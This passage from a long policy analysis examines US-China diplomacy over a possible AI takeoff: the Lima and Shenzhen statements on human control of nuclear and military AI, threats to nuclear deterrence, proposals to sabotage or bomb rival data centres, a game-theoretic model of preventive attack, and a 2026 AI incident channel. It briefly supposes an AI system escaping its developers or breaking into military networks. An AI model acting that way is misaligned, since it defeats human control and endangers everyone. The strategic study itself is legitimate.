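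Sullivan's account is therefore probably accurate about Chinese officials in 2024 but of little use for predicting how they would respond now, since he says their urgency has increased. Center sees a different obstacle. Chinese leaders might see American warnings about AI as an opening to sell their own models around the world while the Americans hesitated. They could respond the same way to a warning about a takeoff if it came without evidence that the danger also applied to Chinese systems.

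### The wording of the two readouts

The sentence on nuclear decisions took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing to the sentence, China would visibly depart from Russia's position.

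A reporter at Sullivan's briefing in Lima said that China had also recently declined to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. When the reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

Each government published its own readout of the Lima meeting instead of signing a joint document, and the nuclear sentence is almost the same in both. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints them together. The White House also wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed prudence in developing AI for military use. The Chinese readout left out both points but included a line about promoting AI "for good and for all".

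The omission probably means little, because the next day the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both points in nearly the American wording.

None of the three versions of the nuclear sentence mentions AI. Its connection to AI comes from the sentences around it and from Sullivan, who told reporters that it was about the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine. Taken literally, it applies equally to an old-fashioned automatic trigger and an advanced AI model.

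Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing about either technology, and he thought the statement's basic principle was a sensible place to start. He had no assurance that Donald Trump would continue the work. Sullivan later said he had urged Trump's team to take up the dialogue, but that it showed little interest until the spring of 2026.

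### What the statement does not cover

The leaders did not define "human control". Sun Chenghao, another Chinese contributor to Sisson's collection, distinguishes between a system that needs a person's approval before it acts and one that acts by itself while a person supervises. He would accept either for nuclear command, provided the human control was real and could be demonstrated. An American official might think the second arrangement broke the agreement. Sun also warns that the human role in such systems is often a formality. A president who relied on an AI system's assessment of an incoming attack and had ten minutes to decide would technically be in control, even if he had no time to question the assessment.

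They also did not agree on any way to verify human control. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles, but counting algorithms or discovering everything an algorithm can do is much harder. To prove that a person makes the launch decision, each government would have to show the other how its most secret command systems work. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who also contributed to Sisson's collection, notes that this much transparency might expose weaknesses or help spies, so one or both sides might refuse.

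The statement also created no channel for notification and no duty to notify. The 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other about certain accidents and warnings. Under the Lima statement, either government could put AI into its missile-warning system, or discover that such a system had malfunctioned, without telling the other.

The statement also places no limit on AI development. A company could go through a takeoff without involving nuclear weapons, and its government could keep the takeoff secret while fully complying with the statement. The lines about AI risk and military prudence are too general to require anything specific.

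Xiao nevertheless calls the understanding a valuable precedent. Xi has already approved its wording, so Chinese officials would not need to ask their leaders before accepting a message that repeated it.

### Calming the fear of a machine with launch authority

If Beijing learned that an American company had built an AI system far more capable than any before it, some Chinese officials might suspect that the Pentagon would let it run U.S. nuclear forces, since it could react faster than any person. A U.S. disclosure could repeat the Lima statement, say that it applied to the new system, and confirm that only the president could order a launch.

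China could not check this assurance, but it would have some reason to believe it, mainly because the United States would want to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions anyway. A president would gain little by handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to an AI system, and would take a huge risk if nobody had fully tested that system.

It would be much less useful if the company had lost control of the system. The leaders in Lima were discussing what governments choose to delegate to AI, whereas an AI system that broke into a military network would be acting without anyone's permission. Chinese officials would then want to know whether the system could reach the nuclear command network and what the Americans were doing to stop it, which a reminder of American policy would not tell them.

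### Threatening a nuclear force while people still decide

A country deters a nuclear attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. China's nuclear force is growing but still much smaller than America's. According to Asia Financial, the US Defense Department estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States had 1,770 deployed.

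Advances in AI could threaten a force of that size in several ways. Submarines survive because they are hard to find, and AI might detect their faint traces by combining data from many sensors. It might also track mobile missile launchers in satellite images as they moved between hiding places. It could help attackers break into the command network and stop an order to fire from reaching the surviving crews. It could also guide interceptors towards any missiles that were launched.

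These effects multiply. Suppose, using invented percentages, that China has 500 warheads, an American first strike destroys 90% of them, and missile defences stop 50% of the rest. Fifty warheads would survive the strike and 25 would reach the United States, which no president would risk. If AI raised these percentages to 98% and 80%, ten warheads would survive and two would get through. Two would still be a catastrophe, but a Chinese planner could no longer be sure that this threat would deter an American president in a crisis, or that the next improvement would not bring the number to zero.

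There are good reasons to doubt that a takeoff would produce this result quickly. A model in a data centre cannot find a submarine without sensors in the right part of the ocean, and those take years to build and install. The defender can also use AI to plan better hiding places or find weaknesses in its own networks. An attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and it could lose several cities if one part failed unexpectedly.

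Cyberattacks on command networks are the most immediate worry because they need little new hardware. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials and companies already saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Nuclear networks are probably much better protected than the ones it could penetrate, but a Chinese commander might not want to rely on that. If part of his network failed for an ordinary reason soon after Washington announced a takeoff, he might mistake the failure for the first stage of an attack. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a malfunction from a hostile act, which would be especially useful in that situation.

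China was worried about threats to its nuclear deterrent well before anyone had reason to expect a takeoff. In May 2025 it issued a joint statement with Russia that criticised operations to disable missiles before launch and Golden Dome, the American plan for a global missile defence. According to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*, the two countries also accused some nuclear powers of trying to weaken other countries' deterrents in pursuit of absolute military dominance. The complaint was not about AI, but a warning of a takeoff would reach people who already believed the United States was trying to do this.

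The Lima sentence cannot reassure Chinese officials, because a person would order the first strike they fear. An American message that dwelt on human control without mentioning submarines or command networks could even make matters slightly worse, since they might suspect that the omission was deliberate.

Kahl has proposed that each country also pledge not to use AI against the other's nuclear command networks. This would address part of the problem directly, and both countries have an interest in it, because a government that has lost contact with its forces cannot order them to stand down. But neither could easily verify the other's compliance, since hackers depend on secrecy and can use the same access for spying and sabotage. The pledge would also not cover submarines, mobile launchers or missile defence.

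If the fear persisted, it could weaken the Lima understanding. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has reason to launch them as soon as it detects an attack. The Pentagon already expected China to hold much of its force at higher readiness by 2030. Faster launches leave less time for human judgement and make it more tempting to rely on automated warnings. China might therefore keep a person formally in charge but leave that person less and less to decide.

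### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that they had agreed on a broader rule about AI, which the administration calls SI. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also described the agreement more narrowly, as requiring human involvement before either country launched a major military operation. A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a target, while a rule about major operations might not. Requiring humans to be involved is also weaker than requiring them to have control.

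The Chinese account also differs. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article did not mention military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

The Shenzhen understanding would therefore cover far more military activity than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Both governments published the same commitment in 2024, while the main source for the 2026 military rule is one American official's television interview. If a Chinese officer received a message citing that rule, he could reasonably reply that his government had never announced it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on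 which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Xi's words may be more useful than Bessent's to a government disclosing a takeoff. They apply to AI in general, so the United States could quote them in a message asking China for help with a system that was escaping its developers' control. They also suggest that Chinese leaders no longer treat the subject as academic, although a leader risks little by making a general remark at a summit.

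The long-running dispute over restrictions also continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition and that American companies had to keep their lead.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three issued a short declaration. They repeated the Reagan-era statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. All three governments published similar versions, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The leaders could evidently agree on a written text during the trip, but they left AI out of it, as Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να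 διεξαχθεί»* (2026) notes alongside the full text.

The promised dialogue would be a natural place to discuss threats to submarines and command networks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. The Americans would also have to raise the subject in front of Russia, which had opposed language like the Lima sentence. If a takeoff began in the next few months, Washington would probably have to address China's fears about its nuclear forces in the warning, with no agreed text to rely on.

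## Proposals to attack a rival's AI project

In March 2025 two technology executives and an AI safety researcher predicted that the great powers would sabotage any country that tried to win a race to superintelligence. In August 2026 a former White House official suggested that Washington study how to stop China from winning, including by bombing data centres as a last resort. Proposals like these make it harder to dismiss the fear that a warning about a takeoff would provoke an attack. How a warning would affect a rival's decision to attack depends on the commitment problem, a problem in the theory of war that the political scientist James Fearon modelled in 1995.

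### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that no great power will rush for dominance through AI, because each knows that its rivals have the motive and the means to stop it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state has a motive to stop a rival that is approaching superintelligence because the rival might keep control of the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone, itself included. The state also has the means, because a large AI project is easy to damage.

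They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The steps of escalation run roughly as follows:

1. Spies find out what the rival's AI project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil its work, for example by degrading a training run.
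3. Hackers openly attack its data centres or their power supply.
4. Bombs or missiles destroy the data centres (a "kinetic" attack).
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want the powers to explain this escalation ladder to one another in advance. They think each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that a government under cyberattack understands the attacker's aim and does not mistake the attack for the start of a general war. They also want inspections to confirm that nobody is secretly racing ahead. Their scheme relies on spies and inspectors to detect a takeoff, rather than on the leading government to announce one.

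Delaney points out that the paper claims both that states will behave this way and that the resulting standoff is the safest realistic path. One can accept the forecast and reject the advice. The advice also has odd consequences. Delaney notes that a government that wanted the standoff to work might build its data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. It might also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor its work and damage it without missiles. But Chinese hackers who could inspect an American data centre could also steal from it, and few American officials would choose that.

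### The CNAS report

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank with close ties to past administrations. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026; lead author Jacob Stokes) supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at human level across a wide range of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It doesn't predict whether this will happen. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it.

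The executive summary of Stokes's report recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might try to keep China from getting AGI. It also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. The summary does not mention military strikes, but press accounts quote passages about them from the body of the report. Stokes reportedly asks the government to examine diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including strikes before China has AGI. In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he starts with sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which he says "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls bombs and missiles the final and most dangerous option.

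TechRadar's headline therefore overstates Stokes's position. Stokes wants officials to know whether and when they could attack, but is not urging them to do it. Still, governments tend to plan for the options they have rehearsed, and a plan to bomb data centres would look alarming to Beijing whatever the intent behind it.

CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with allies and with China, with AGI's possible emergence on the agenda. In the summary, CNAS does not call for Washington to tell Beijing what would trigger an attack, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want attackers to make their intentions known.

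Stokes also said at an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. If the Chinese government discovered a takeoff at home and was thinking of telling Washington, it would have to consider that its message might provide that intelligence.

CNAS also argues in the report that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. A government that believed this would have less reason to attack at the first sign of a takeoff.

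### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a declining state cannot rely on today's bargain to last. It may then start a war even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once it is weaker.

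In a simple version of his model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. The winner of a war gets all of it permanently. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, or a war in any later period with probability p − Δ. Fighting reduces its payoff by c, whenever the war happens. It values each period at δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1.

If the declining state waits, its rival can concede at most all of today's stake. Tomorrow the rival will be stronger and will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most as much as taking everything today and going to war tomorrow.

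Fighting today instead has an advantage, which is that the state's chance of holding the stake in all later periods is higher by Δ. Those periods are together worth δ/(1 − δ), so the advantage is worth δΔ/(1 − δ). Against this, the state has only a chance p of holding today's stake when it could have had all of it, which costs it 1 − p. It also pays for the war today and not a period later, which costs it an extra c − δc, or c(1 − δ). It attacks if the advantage is greater than these two losses:

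δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c(1 − δ).

When δ = 0.9, p = 0.4 and Δ = 0.3, the left side is 2.7. If war costs 2, the right side is 0.8, so the state attacks. If war costs 25, the right side is 3.1, so it stays at peace.

The formula gives the right answer in both cases but overstates the likelihood of war for costs between them. It assumes that the declining state could still gain by fighting after the shift. In this example, fighting then would cost the state 2 for a 10% chance of winning a stake worth 10 in total, an expected gain of only 1, so it would do better to give up everything without a fight. Waiting is therefore worth 1, the value of today's stake, and fighting now is worth 4 − c, where c is the cost of war. The state attacks only if war costs less than 3, although the formula puts the limit at 21.

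A loss of 3 is 30% of the value of holding the whole stake forever. China would lose much more than that in a nuclear exchange, but much less if it launched a cyberattack that drew a mild response. So in this model, China's decision to attack depends mostly on whether it thinks it could keep the fighting limited. The model also assumes that the leader would concede everything today to avoid a war. A real leader would offer far less, which makes waiting less attractive.

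### What a warning changes

A warning could change the declining state's beliefs about how large the shift will be, how soon it will come, and how likely an attack is to work. The table varies these beliefs one at a time, with the cost of war fixed at 2 and δ at 0.9. All the numbers are invented.

| What the declining state believes | Value of fighting now | Best value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
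| Its chance of winning will fall from 40% to 35% next period | 2.0 | 2.35 | Wait |
| Its chance will fall from 40% to 10% next period | 2.0 | 1.0 | Attack |
| Its chance will fall from 40% to 10%, but a period later | 2.0 | 2.8 | Wait |
| Its chance is only 25% now and will fall to 10% next period | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |

The first two rows contain the argument that disclosure provokes an attack. If the Chinese government's advisers doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, it expects American AI to shift the balance only a little, and it waits. If Washington then convinces it that a takeoff has begun, it expects a large shift and attacks. Only the Chinese government's belief differs between the two rows, since American capabilities and Chinese forces are the same in both.

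In the third row the shift is just as large, but the state can take what the leader concedes today and still attack next period if it has to. A warning that a takeoff may begin within a year or so leaves China in roughly this position. If the warning is that a takeoff began two months ago, China may be in the second row's position, believing this is its last chance to attack. An early warning gives the two governments time to reach an agreement before either has to decide whether to attack. A warning alone does not remove the danger, because the state in the third row attacks a period later if nothing has changed.

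The fourth row shows the effect of a poor chance of success. A warning would make an attack look more promising if it named the company and showed how much it depended on one data centre, but less promising if it left out such details and was sent after the company had spread its work over several sites. China would also learn from any warning that the Americans are alert, which usually makes sabotage less attractive.

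In the model, though, an attack that works settles everything for good. Nobody expects that of a strike on a data centre.

### Whether an attack would only cause a delay

*Against racing to AGI* calls it implausible that the threat of sabotage could permanently halt AI progress, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. If an attack delays the shift in power by one period, the attacker protects at most what it stood to lose in that period, and it has to attack again before the next one. Each attack also gives the victim a reason to build better defences. A missile can destroy chips, which are slow to replace, but a copy of the model's weights can survive on a few drives elsewhere.

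A takeoff may also be hard to disrupt because it does not depend on any one training run. According to METR, Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 came mainly from AI doing more of the research, so a hacker who ruined one run there would not have affected most of that work.

Defenders of MAIM reply that a large AI project is harder to protect than it looks. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* says that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Delaney adds that even a successful move to bunkers or scattered sites would cost money and take time, during which China might catch up. China could also plant malicious code in an American model, or just claim that it had. The US military might then be afraid to use the model for anything important, which would reduce the advantage that China feared.

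Delay can also be valuable to a state that can use the time. China could use six months to steal the model, spread out its nuclear forces or negotiate. This makes an attack more sensible than the objection suggests, but only if the attacker risks and spends little, so it supports sabotage much more than missile strikes.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only missiles could still threaten them, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. An American company that secured its data centres just before its government disclosed a takeoff would lower China's chance of a successful cyberattack, but might leave Beijing with a choice between bombing and doing nothing. Data centres should still be secured, because thieves and criminals threaten them too, but a government should not assume that each improvement in security makes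 an attack less likely.

### Whether the rival would notice, and when it would act

A country cannot deter a rival's AI takeoff by threatening sabotage if it cannot see the takeoff happening. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a race for superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, in part because the rules of engagement are far less clear. CNAS says its four phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually and out of sight.

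Supporters of MAIM can answer that China would not need a perfect view of the leader's project. Delaney expects most takeoffs to last long enough for Beijing to notice. In that case, silence would give the leader little protection against attack. If a takeoff were too fast for Beijing to notice, silence might protect the leader for as long as the secret held, and a warning would end that protection. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for a very fast takeoff, which is also the kind that a government would have the least time to discover and keep secret.

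It is also unclear what would count as going too far. AI research speeds up by degrees, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event that everyone recognises. Delaney describes how the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that China never saw a good moment to object. He replies that vague thresholds can still deter. Russia, for example, is more careful because it does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. He adds that a state can reveal its limits as it goes, by starting with a minor cyberattack and waiting for a response.

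The second reply works only if the victim recognises the signal. Data centres lose power and training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so an attacker that wanted to send a message would have to admit responsibility and give up the deniability that makes sabotage attractive. This is probably why Hendrycks and his co-authors stress explaining the ladder beforehand.

A disclosure could give China a clear threshold for attacking, which it would otherwise lack. Officials in Beijing who wanted to attack might struggle to get agreement while the evidence showed only gradual progress. If the United States announced that a takeoff had begun, they could point to a specific date and an American admission. Washington could reduce this risk by reporting the pace of research regularly from an early stage, so that no single report looked like the signal to attack.

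### Cyberattacks and missile strikes

Hacking a data centre and bombing one are different kinds of attack, and most arguments about MAIM go wrong by treating them as differing only in scale. Delaney lists China's options from mild to extreme: cyberattacks; unattributed sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables; assassination of leading researchers; conventional missile strikes; nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure; and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China is far less likely to use the later options than the earlier ones.

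States already hack one another constantly. Stokes, quoted in a Bulgarian press report, says that they partly accept this as conduct short of war, whereas bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. An attacker can also deny a cyberattack, and can stop it. But a cyberattack may achieve little. Delaney counts an attack as serious only if it sets American AI back by six months, which hackers might not manage without help from insiders.

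Iran set a precedent for physical attacks in March 2026, when it hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and the fighting had already begun. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centres will be in their own countries, which gives them some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

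The missile option also favours the United States. American bombers and cruise missiles could hit Chinese data centres with conventional explosives. The Chinese missiles known to have the range to hit most American data centres carry nuclear warheads, and an American officer who saw one on radar would have to assume a nuclear attack. China has also said since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It might break that promise if the state's existence were threatened, but doing so to slow down a software project would be an extraordinary step. A Chinese government that disclosed a takeoff would therefore have more reason than an American one to worry about a strike like those Stokes describes.

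### Whether fear of retaliation would prevent an attack

No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major war directly against each other, and Delaney expects China to fear that bombing American soil would start one. AI data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on them as larger than China intended. He adds that attacking another country's civilian AI projects is so far outside normal conduct that Chinese institutions might not be able to decide to do it in time, even if there were good reasons to.

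One reply is that fear of nuclear war influences both governments. The American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining supremacy through AI, so Washington might back down. China could escalate slowly and look for a settlement at each step. Another reply is that nuclear weapons may not deter a state that expects to lose its own, although Lawfare leaves open whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence at all. Either side could also misjudge the situation. China has issued many "final warnings" over the years without acting on them, so the Americans might ignore a real one.

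Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he estimates a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it took such action, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States would back down. By these rough estimates, the chance of all three is about 25%.

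The first two numbers give a 42% chance that China both expects disempowerment and attacks effectively. If a warning made Beijing certain of the danger and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to 60%. The increase is not larger because Delaney already thinks China will probably see the danger without help. These figures are one analyst's guesses, useful mainly for showing where a warning would enter the calculation. Hacking and sabotage presumably account for most of the probability.

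History gives some reason to think a military strike is less likely than the theory implies. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the declining state in Fearon's sense, since it had the only atomic bombs and knew the Soviet Union would eventually build some, but it did not attack. In 1964 President Johnson's advisers considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test, when China could not have hit back at American cities, and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was much less protected than a nuclear superpower, since it had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally willing to fight for it. However, American leaders in the 1940s did not think the Soviet bomb would end the United States as a great power, whereas a Chinese leader might think American superintelligence would do that to China.

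### The Chinese reaction

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, called the CNAS proposals "a dangerous delusion" and described talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism. It treated the report as a sign of official thinking because CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later worked in the White House and Stokes had worked there too. It also complained that the mainstream American press had largely ignored the report.

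The commentary objected to a "preemptive strike", though such a strike would be preventive rather than preemptive. It also warned about the precedent, arguing that the global digital order will collapse once any country can label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The same argument would apply to a Chinese attack on American data centres. The commentary did not threaten such an attack, and it called for open international cooperation on AI.

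State media write partly for foreign readers, so a newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they felt cornered, but it is better evidence of how they would interpret an American warning. Officials who believe that influential Americans want to bomb their data centres may suspect that a message about a takeoff is a first step toward demanding that China stop its own work, and that force would come next. An American president who disclosed a takeoff could say that the United States was not threatening Chinese AI projects, but this assurance would be less credible because the US government recently held an exercise on how to attack those projects.

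### Would disclosure provoke an attack?

A warning can convince doubters that a large shift is coming, suggest that little time remains, and give advocates of an attack a date to organise around. Even a message that only described the sender's lead accurately might have all of these effects.

Critics could object that this argument assumes the leader can keep the takeoff secret, which it may be unable to do. If China learned of the takeoff from its spies, it would expect the same shift, with less time left and more reason for suspicion. Similarly, MAIM's own advocates want inspections because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack as a precaution.

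A disclosure can also change the expected shift. If Washington announced that the company had slowed down and offered proof, China would have grounds to believe that the shift would come later. This would move it from the table's second row towards the third. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each tries to go faster. But a pause is easy to reverse because the company would still know how to resume, so it allows time for an agreement without solving the commitment problem.

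*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient so that attacking it would be less worthwhile. The paper traces the danger to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Its proposal draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and so had less need to strike first. The aim is to deter conflict without disrupting technological progress.

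In Fearon's terms, resilience in the leading country makes an attack less likely to work. Resilience in the rival could do more to prevent one, because China would expect a smaller shift in power if it were confident that its networks and nuclear forces would survive American superintelligence. But Washington has little desire to help China become more resilient, and some measures that would reassure Beijing, such as better-hidden missiles, would worry the Pentagon. Both kinds of resilience take years to build, so a government that starts when it discovers a takeoff will have to warn its rival before they are ready.

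## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. An official who wanted to warn Beijing about a takeoff would think of using it, since the older crisis lines have no staff trained to judge a claim about AI. But in mid-November the public still did not know who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. Both governments had also been thinking of accidents and misuse, whereas a takeoff might go as its developers planned.

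### From Beijing in May to New York in September

The channel grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a narrower "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) says he expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. The first session took place about four months later.

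Around the start of September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes its two conditions: the talks should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and Washington should first show that any rules bound its own companies. The think tank argues that Washington had already largely met the second condition. For example, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

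The Americans mainly wanted to talk about cyberattacks. They suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-enabled attacks. On 8 September, Bessent ruled out anything more ambitious, saying that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not.

The first session was part of the trade talks held in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* names the leaders as Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who already ran the trade negotiations. The idea of a channel seems to have come from the United States. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.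 On 24 September, with Xi in Washington for a state visit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### The two official texts

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are three sentences long.

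| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

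The sentences match so closely that the negotiators had probably agreed on a common text. The channel is therefore better documented than the understanding on humans in military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November and which rests mainly on his word. Small differences in wording can still mislead. UDN's *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026), a report in a Taiwanese newspaper, changed "by November" to "before November", which would have made the next exchange due a month earlier than in the Chinese text.

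The two names for the technology could cause worse confusion. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*) and kept writing "AI". To most researchers, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, and a literal Chinese translation means the same. Washington might send a note about a serious "SI incident" because an ordinary AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers. A Chinese duty officer could think the note meant that the United States had built a superintelligence and lost control of it. The two sides could prevent this with a one-page glossary.

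Neither text defines an incident, makes reporting compulsory, sets a deadline for reports or names an office to receive them. In these respects the agreement is more like the 1963 hotline agreement than the 1971 agreement, which required notification.

The gaps remained partly because the two sides had little time. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by CCTV, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that September had been too rushed and that both sides planned to discuss specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the open questions, including how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The American government had not published its own agenda by then, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

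### Bessent's speech, Shenzhen and "joint guardrails"

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China. He had earlier suggested that the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

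EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

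This reversed Trump's earlier position. On 29 September he had said that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*. It is hard to know how far to rely on the new promise of joint guardrails. Trump had already mentioned guardrails after the Beijing summit in May. In August Bessent used the word for measures to keep models away from non-state actors, and in September Trump wrote that America's guardrail was its Justice Department. If the joint guardrails are limits on AI development, they would matter far more for a takeoff than the channel does, because a government could combine a warning with an offer that both sides had already discussed.

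### Who runs the channel, and what is not public

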